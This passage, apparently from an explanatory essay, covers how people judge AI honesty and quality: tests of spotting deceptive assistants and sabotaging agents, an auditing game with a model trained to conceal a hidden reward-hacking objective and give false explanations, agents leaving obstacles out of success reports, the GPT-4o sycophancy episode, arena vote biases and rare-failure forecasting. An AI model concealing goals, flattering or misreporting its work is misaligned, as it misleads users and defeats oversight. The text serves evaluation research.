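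Hedging is an even less dependable cue. It was a sign of the liar in the RogueAI game, but Steyvers and colleagues found that it can help readers when it matches the model's real uncertainty. A user who learned from the game to distrust hedging would also distrust answers that hedge accurately.

The honest agents were not entirely straightforward either. In the password story, the honest chatbot had been shut down by a malfunction that embarrassed it, and it was instructed to mention this only if asked about that time. A player who correctly noticed that it was holding something back, and shut it off for that reason, would have chosen the wrong agent.

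The game shows that a user can miss a consistent difference between an honest and a deceptive agent while questioning both. It can't establish how well people detect deception by AI in general, because the facts were fictional, the deception came from a prompt, the festival visitors had little at stake, and GPT-4.1 was already old when the results appeared.

### Reading transcripts of dishonest assistants

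People did better in two of the three tests in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026). About 420 people, recruited online and experienced in evaluating AI, answered a mixture of questions, some of which showed them a transcript and asked whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. They could use the internet and took about three minutes per question on average across all the tasks.

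The transcripts came from three sources. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly tutor secretly tries to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant defends wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary office task while secretly doing something harmful, such as moving money to an unauthorised account.

| Source | Deceptive transcripts | Individual raters correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
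|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 43.8% | 57.8% |

The second column shows roughly what a rater would score by calling every assistant suspicious without reading anything. The raters beat that score fairly comfortably on Hidden Agenda and only slightly on Web of Lies, and they did much worse than it on SHADE-Arena.

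This order makes sense if people mainly notice what looks wrong on the surface. A tutor who keeps steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address behaves like a familiar kind of con artist. In Web of Lies, raters could look up the disputed fact. Sabotage in an office task may be a single wrong amount in a long series of routine steps, and a rater has to compare each step with the instructions to find it. Xu and colleagues found that people did catch agents whose misbehaviour resembled everyday fraud.

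The way the researchers chose the transcripts makes all three scores harder to interpret. For Hidden Agenda, they made the harmless examples by cutting off real conversations early and having GPT-4o-mini write the rest, so raters may have noticed a difference in style. For SHADE-Arena, they counted a transcript as harmless if the agent had not completed its secret task. These transcripts could include failed attempts, and a rater who spotted one would have been marked wrong. The 43.8% may therefore understate raters' ability.

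One attempt to help the raters had GPT-5-mini break each problem into smaller questions, answer the ones it was confident about, pass the rest to people and then combine the answers. This method gave the wrong verdict on all 17 deceptive-behaviour transcripts in the test. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about matters such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor had a hidden motive, which a user focused on gardening could easily overlook too.

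### Five conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

Meeting the same assistant repeatedly should make its dishonesty easier to notice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students had five conversations with an assistant, each lasting at most five minutes and often only about one minute. The assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student about a question the student had been unsure of. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

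| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth, with correct answers shown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who never saw the correct answers trusted an assistant equally whether it had misled them four times or been right four times. Seeing the answers made students more careful, but the assistant with the worst possible record still persuaded most of them.

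These were separate experiments with different students. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not, and had the assistant argue against the correct answer each student was surest of. Among students who talked with the assistant and saw the answers, it persuaded 67% if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among those who talked with it but didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

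More exposure therefore improved judgment only when students could check the assistant's answers. In Funder's terms, evidence about the assistant's record was not available to the other students. Real users often can't check the answers either, because they tend to ask about things they don't already know.

Confession is the other good way to catch a liar. The assistants gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one, so a retreat was very strong evidence that the answer was false. Retreats were more common when the student had disagreed at the start (11%) than when the student had agreed (2.6%), so pushing back may help. But nearly half of the retreats concerned one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the false answer was especially hard to defend.

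Newer models may also give up false positions less often. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 didn't give up its position in any of 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough puzzle by then, but GPT-4.5 had still given up its position in 4.6% of its false arguments on the remaining puzzles.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A model may also have a reason to mislead that no user's question will uncover. In 2025 Anthropic ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). This gave it odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Marks and colleagues, who ran the game,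 report that three teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B to see which methods could expose it. They had Claude question it in 100 short conversations at each stage of its training. At first the model often revealed its objective. After further training to hide it, the model almost never did, even when Claude already knew the objective and asked about it directly.

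In one of their examples, the model explains photosynthesis, gives an efficiency figure both as a percentage and as odds, and recommends some documentaries. The user asks why it added the odds. Before the training in concealment, the model answered that reward models favour such habits. Afterwards, it described the odds as "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful." The user had noticed the relevant behaviour and asked about it directly, but still got a plausible false explanation.

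More time can make up for this only if the model sometimes reveals something about its objective. In the original game, one indirect way of prompting the model did this in 11.4% of samples, and another did so in 1.2%. If the samples are independent, 20 tries with the better method have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The weaker method would need about 190 tries to reach 90%, which an investigator can run but a casual user won't. On the later model, both methods almost always failed, so even hundreds of tries might have revealed nothing.

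Access to the model's internal activity was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern in it that appeared both when the model displayed its odd habits and when it processed the training documents that described them. But they already knew the objective, and say they are unsure whether finding this pattern would have helped a team that didn't. Researchers had also deliberately trained both models to hide something. These cases therefore show that a conversation can fail completely as a test of honesty, but not how often commercial models have anything to hide.

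### What an agent leaves out of its report

An agent can mislead its user without saying anything false. *Information manipulation theory*, one of the theories Markowitz and Levine tested, predicts that people deceive each other most often by leaving things out. An agent might similarly finish a task without a file it needed, then report success and not mention the missing file.

As with the 60 days, there could be several causes. The agent may have lost track of the obstacle, judged it too minor to mention, or learned that reports of success get better ratings. If the agent names the obstacle as soon as the user asks what went wrong, it probably hadn't lost track of it, but the user still can't tell which of the other two causes applies.

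A chat before the work begins can't show whether an agent will report problems, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The user could ask whether it would report a missing file, but it would almost certainly say yes, and it might recognise the question as a test. The user has to judge the agent by the record of what it did. Even that record needs careful reading, as peralice found when Fable 5.2's explanations differed only slightly from its code.

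Suppose the woman does let the model manage her email, and it reports that it has replied to all five messages from her landlord. The report is true, but it leaves out that the attachment to the fifth message wouldn't open and that the model wrote a polite reply without reading the attachment. She will learn about the attachment only if she opens the message herself.

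## What quick preference votes between AI answers measure

Voters on public comparison sites choose which of two answers they prefer. This is easier than judging a model's honesty, for example whether it would mention an unopened attachment, and people have now cast millions of these votes. Developers and buyers often treat the totals as a measure of which model is best, so it matters why voters prefer one answer to another.

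### From votes to ratings

The best-known of these sites opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and that they see the models' names only after voting. Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation before voting, but few do. The first 243,329 conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and most conversations in 2025 were still a single exchange.

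A single exchange can still involve a lot of reading. *What Wins a Vote?* reports a median answer length of 691 tokens on the French site Compar:IA, so reading two answers of that length properly would take most people about four minutes.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

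P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200. A should then win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. A 10-point lead gives A only a 51% chance. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, because it assumes that if one model beats a second, it will usually also beat the models that the second beats.

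The ratings have no natural zero, so Arena sets the scale by giving an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. The ratings also don't measure whether an answer was good. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted its ratings as Arena does and counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, so two excellent answers can have the same effect as two useless ones.

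### How often voters match experts

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had UC Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles again. These experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with them 73 to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues consider high.

Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because GPT-4-Turbo took part in every battle and was much stronger than its opponents. The experts preferred it 83 to 89% of the time and the crowd 76 to 81%. Two judges who usually pick the same model will often agree, even if they disagree about which battles were the exceptions. The "by chance" columns show how often the judges would agree if each picked GPT-4-Turbo at their actual overall rate but chose independently.

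| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13B battles | By chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

By this estimate, the crowd matched the first expert no more often than chance on the Llama battles, and beat chance by 5 to 12 points in the other comparisons. The estimate assumes that every judgment picked a winner, and with so few battles, gaps of several points could be luck. But it suggests that one vote provides little information about a particular pair of answers beyond the fact that the stronger model usually wins. The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was stronger overall, but this was easy to judge because the models were so far apart.

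Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how factual accuracy and style each affected the average voter's choice. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The table converts their estimates into the chance that one answer beats another that is otherwise the same.

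| Difference in the first answer's favour or against it | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Roughly three times as long | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Voters almost never choose an answer with an accuracy score of 0, but they are much less sensitive to smaller errors. By these estimates, an answer with an accuracy score of 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were three times as long.

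The scoring model's mistakes may make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. When a second model scored a sample of the same answers, the two models put an estimated 81% of them in the same broad band (low, middle or high), and they often disagreed about the middle scores. If some answers scored 7 were actually fully accurate, voters would have had no reason to prefer answers scored 10 for their accuracy.

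The averages also hide differences in taste. A table helps an answer on average, but an estimated 42% of voters prefer the version without one, and 46% dislike emoji. A single ranking can't represent voters with opposite preferences, no matter how many votes it includes.

### Length and bold type

Length had a large effect on votes in *RSI Arena*, an experiment in which ten AI agents each turned the same basic model into a chat assistant. Conference attendees in San Francisco and visitors to a website then compared the assistants' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. That share rose from 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the other to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times the length.

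Careless voting probably doesn't explain this. The researchers threw out votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. They also added comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks.

The raw 72% doesn't separate length from the other features that tend to come with it. *What Wins a Vote?* tries to separate them using about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. It controls for which model wrote each answer, since some models are both better and wordier. Each percentage below is the increase in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the competing answer. A 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 54%.

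| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Length | – | 8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | 16.8% |

The estimates for formatting shrink when the analysis includes answer length, because longer answers usually contain more formatting. Varied vocabulary has the largest effect in the last column. This may partly reflect a preference for specific, technical content, which would be sensible.

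Bold type raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the voter had sent one message, but by only 7.4% when the voter had sent several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. This may be because voters rely on whatever stands out on the page until they have better evidence, such as how a model responds to a correction. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have been more careful readers from the start.

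### Style as bias and style as quality

On one reading, these effects are errors. Bold type doesn't make a claim true, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognising a correct answer. A site that ranks models by such votes rewards developers for making answers look impressive.

The other reading is that presentation is part of a good answer. Headings help people find the part they need, and a longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one omits. In *RSI Arena*, the lowest-rated model in the first round gave answers with a median length of 473 characters, and a fifth of them were under 150. Voters who voted against it may have wanted more help than it gave.

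Some details in the French data fit this second reading. Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers of below-average length but by only 6.3% among longer ones, as we would expect if people want a complete answer and care little about length beyond that. Code blocks helped in programming tasks and hurt in writing tasks, which suggests that voters notice whether the formatting suits the task. The comparison by task is rough, though, because it infers each prompt's task from keywords.

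Neither pattern rules out bias, since a reader who is impressed by length could also stop being impressed after the first page. To settle the question, researchers would have to show voters the same content with and without the formatting, an experiment that *What Wins a Vote?* recommends. Until someone runs it, it is safest to assume that both readings are partly right and that real quality probably explains more of the effect among very short answers.

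### What style control can correct

Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has used *style control*. This method adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model's chance of winning depends on the gap in ratings plus the differences in length, headings, lists and bold type. Arena estimates from the votes how much each difference usually helps, then reports the ratings the models would have if their answers looked alike.

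The adjustment can change the ranking drastically. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable, which shows only that it matches what they already thought, so *What Wins a Vote?* compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting made the match slightly worse on all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. Each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the largest comparison didn't include GPT-5.3, so the result doesn't show whether its move to first was justified.

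Style control adjusts for length whether the extra text is padding or useful detail. If better answers are usually longer, it attributes part of their advantage to length and removes it. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the researchers held extra battles between two of the leading models, one trained by NVIDIA and one trained by GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's won 39 of 65 and Astra's won 18, with the rest undecided. Yet with style control, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,054 and 1,061 respectively. Someone choosing between them for everyday use might reasonably prefer NVIDIA's, because style is part of the answers they will read.

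The method also corrects only for the four features it counts, none of which measures whether an answer agrees with everything the user believes.

### Stricter voters, same ranking

Most of Arena's votes compare two answers, but voters can also choose "both are bad" if neither is good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this option to test whether people's standards change. They collected 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions of GPT-4.

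For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But among votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share held steady during 2024, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

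Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a voter picks the better answer if it meets her standard and otherwise rejects both. When her standard rises, she rejects more pairs, but she doesn't need to remember a standard to tell which of two answers is better.

The share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month even among people who kept returning, as far as their network addresses could identify them, so the increase doesn't come only from new, fussier visitors. Newcomers who arrived later also judged more harshly on their first vote, presumably because they had used better chatbots elsewhere by then.

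People may also have started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out completely, because the data contain no prompts, only labels for features such as language and difficulty. Adjusting for those labels lowered the increase only to about 1.6 points, and the increase for easy English prompts was still 1.30 points. Voters may also have become better at noticing flaws, but then they should probably have chosen the stronger model more often, and in 2024 they didn't.

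Absolute judgments of AI therefore go out of date. The woman with the landlord called her model smart after three exchanges, but she was comparing it, perhaps without realising, with whatever she had used before. She might have been less impressed by the same model a year later. Across Arena, an average model from August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end.

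Relative judgments stay valid longer than absolute ones, because a 100-point lead means roughly the same thing in any month. But a buyer can't tell from that lead whether either model is good enough for the job. A site can partly correct the absolute judgments by keeping some old models in circulation. When Chen and colleagues measured the monthly drift on other models' battles and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

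### Selective testing and close races

A stable ranking can still mislead if developers choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest score favours lucky versions as well as good ones. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce this 17-point gap. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. An equally good opponent would then be expected to win 47% of votes against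 it instead of 50%.

Larger gains require versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, but their figures are hard to reconcile, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Part of any such gain would be legitimate, because the company would be releasing a model that people do like better. The part due to luck should gradually disappear if Arena keeps collecting votes after the release.

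Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. In November 2024 the company asked Arena why voters seemed to see its model less often than those of commercial rivals. The next month Arena published a policy that committed it to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still found that in early 2025 a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but recommend that Arena limit it and publish every score.

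Even scores from honest votes may not establish which model is first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most affected Arena's ranking. Removing two of them, 0.003% of the total, put a different model at the top. Because they chose these votes for their influence, removing two random votes would not necessarily do the same. The result mostly shows that the leading models were almost tied, so knowing which one ranked first is of very little use to a buyer.

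Chiang and colleagues partly addressed this problem in Arena by giving each rating a margin of error and ranking one model below another only when their margins didn't overlap. Models that are too close to separate can therefore share a place, but readers who look only at the top name miss this. The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller comparison with carefully written questions and expert judges, was harder to change. Huang and colleagues think the questions and judges are the likely reason.

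### When developers train on approval

Votes have more influence once developers use them to change a model. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit elsewhere.

In the second round of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models came closer to NVIDIA's in style-controlled ratings. The model with the shortest answers gained the most, after its agent raised their median length from 61 to 508 tokens. Longer answers don't explain every gain, since another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Scores on ability tests hardly changed, and these changes had no clear relation to the changes in ratings.

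Developers can also train on the reactions of ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more *sycophantic* (too eager to please) than the one before it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

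The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It doesn't say how much of the effect came from this new reward. The mechanism resembles the one Wen and colleagues tested, in which a model learns to win approval without becoming more accurate.

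OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in *A/B tests*, which give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. These tests measured thumbs up and down, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk at length to each new model in what the company also calls "vibe checks", said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about the change in tone and style. No tester specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured it.

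OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The users' ratings may have accurately shown whether people liked the answers, but they were a poor guide to whether the model was good for people. A user who is told that quitting her job is a brave idea can press thumbs-up long before she learns how quitting turns out. The experts had talked to the model for longer and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so they could judge it by more than whether they enjoyed its answers.

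One release is too little evidence to conclude that experts' hunches are better than large tests, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. But a hunch can be a good reason to look for a problem that nobody has measured, and a few long conversations testing the update might have identified this one.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would refine its training and add safeguards for honesty. A few days later, it announced changes to how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try new versions early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.

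## What many short judgments add up to

When OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, it trusted many users' ratings over a few testers' hunches. Trusting the larger set of judgments is often sensible because errors that differ from one judgment to the next tend to cancel out, but adding more judgments doesn't remove an error they all share. The value of many short judgments therefore depends on what varied between them, which could be the judges, the conversations or both.

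### Pooling the judges

Suppose several people read the same short chats with a number of different models and rate how honest each model is. Let *r* be a typical judge's accuracy and *c* the agreement between two typical judges, both measured as correlations. The average of *k* judges' ratings then has an accuracy of

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

With *r* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.30, ten judges together reach a correlation of 0.20 × √(10/3.7), or about 0.33. In the rates used earlier, that is 66 correct judgments in 100, compared with 60 for a single judge. Adding more judges cannot raise the correlation above 0.20/√0.30, or about 0.37.

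The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the quirks of individual judges. If all the judges overrate confident prose, its average rating will also be too high.

The two correlations also show how much bias the judges share. If the judges had only the truth in common, their agreement would be just *r*², or 0.04. The remaining 0.26 must come from something else they share.

| Number of judges | Accuracy if they share only the truth (*c* = 0.04) | Accuracy if they also share a bias (*c* = 0.30) |
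|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.37 |

A researcher could truthfully report a reliability of 0.81 for the biased panel's ratings, even though their accuracy is 0.33. The reliability figure comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened. Applied to a panel, the formula is *n*ρ/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the reliability of one judge (Evans, *Spearman-Brown formula*, 2021). For ten judges with *c* = 0.30, it gives 0.81.

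Dividing that reliability by *c*, taking the square root and multiplying by *r* gives the pooled accuracy again. Reversing this calculation converted the pooled accuracy of 0.76 for nine judges of silent teaching clips into about 0.50 for a single judge.

The formula seems to work on real ratings. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) reports that a simple equation predicted the accuracy of averaged ratings extremely well for panels of any size. Extra judges soon add little. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a panel of *k* experts is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is now the correlation between the experts' errors. If ρ is 0.30, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits are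 often remarkably low.

The calculation assumes that all judges are similarly accurate and that every pair agrees to a similar degree. The best way past the ceiling is to combine judges with different biases. Suppose one large crowd overrates polish and another, equally accurate, has an unrelated bias. Each crowd alone levels off at 0.37, but the average of the two reaches about 0.49. A few tenancy lawyers who look up the statute may therefore improve a panel more than another thousand casual readers would.

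Pooling also works only if each judge is better than chance. In the five-minute Turing tests, judges correctly identified the human only 27% of the time when the machine was GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt. If nine such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 7% of the time.

### Waiting for a rare behaviour

A panel cannot notice a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations it reads. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it misbehaves in none of *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it does so in at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

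| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in 10 chats | In 100 chats | In 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Someone who tries a model ten times will usually miss a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred. On a service with a million conversations each day, that fault would occur 10,000 times a day.

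Testers can also use this calculation to find which failure rates a clean record rules out. If *n* trials show no failures, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. Three messages are too few for this approximation, but for the woman who exchanged three with a chatbot, the exact calculation gives a limit of 63%, so three honest replies are compatible with a model that lies more than half the time.

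The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether extra training made a small model less likely to write code that could leak a password-like secret. In 2,000 tries, the model would typically have no failures with or without the training. That would put both failure rates below 0.15%, but it wouldn't show whether the training helped. They needed a few hundred thousand tries to find that out.

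*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the limit as a cautious estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose one model has no failures in 10 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 26%, and another has 3 in 1,000, which gives about 0.8%. A buyer who compared only the limits would reject the first model because it had few trials. A better estimate would start from what is already known about similar models and adjust for the new trials.

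### When the test chats are the wrong chats

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones that matter. Suppose 5% of a model's real conversations are with users in distress, and it gives dangerous advice in 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1%. A tester who has 1,000 conversations about programming without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. With 100,000 such conversations, the limit would fall to 0.003%, even though the true rate would still be 1%.

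Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, without some assumption connecting test inputs to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Much of that gap is intentional, since the prompts imitate people trying to misuse a model, but it means that a clean result provides little evidence about ordinary use.

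The trials also have to be independent. Test sets often contain many variations on one template, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the next. If each template has *m* variations whose results correlate at ρ, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the same expression that applies to a panel of like-minded judges. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%, although Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate.

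### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A model can give a harmless reply to a request and still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

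An automatic grader decided which replies were harmful, and with so many tries it had many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed by mistake. Only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, appeared to succeed, so the grader's error rate was probably lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's harmless replies.

Developers need to predict such failures from far fewer queries than a released model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad reply among *n* queries is

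1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose 999 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad reply and one has a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of at least one bad reply is about 19%, and the riskiest query contributes roughly half of it. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the worst queries, including ones that nobody has tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues use the ten highest probabilities in the test set to forecast the probability for the worst query in a larger set. After a logarithmic transformation, the highest values tend to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases. They extend that line from 1,000 queries to 100,000 to make the forecast.

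They tested this method on several Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sizes tested, 72% were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

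Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the average error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold. All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from under one in a million to 19%.

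Later methods mostly try to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, in which they altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model fails 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each failure, the original's failure rate is 0.01%. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures.

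Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blended a model with a less safe version of itself. Reichherzer and colleagues developed a related method that needs at most about 1,000 graded replies. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. But all of these methods require access to a model's weights or full output probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

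The best method may also depend on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. One method usually did best when both kinds of error counted equally, but another, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead tries to train agents so that a small test set is enough to forecast their worst case.

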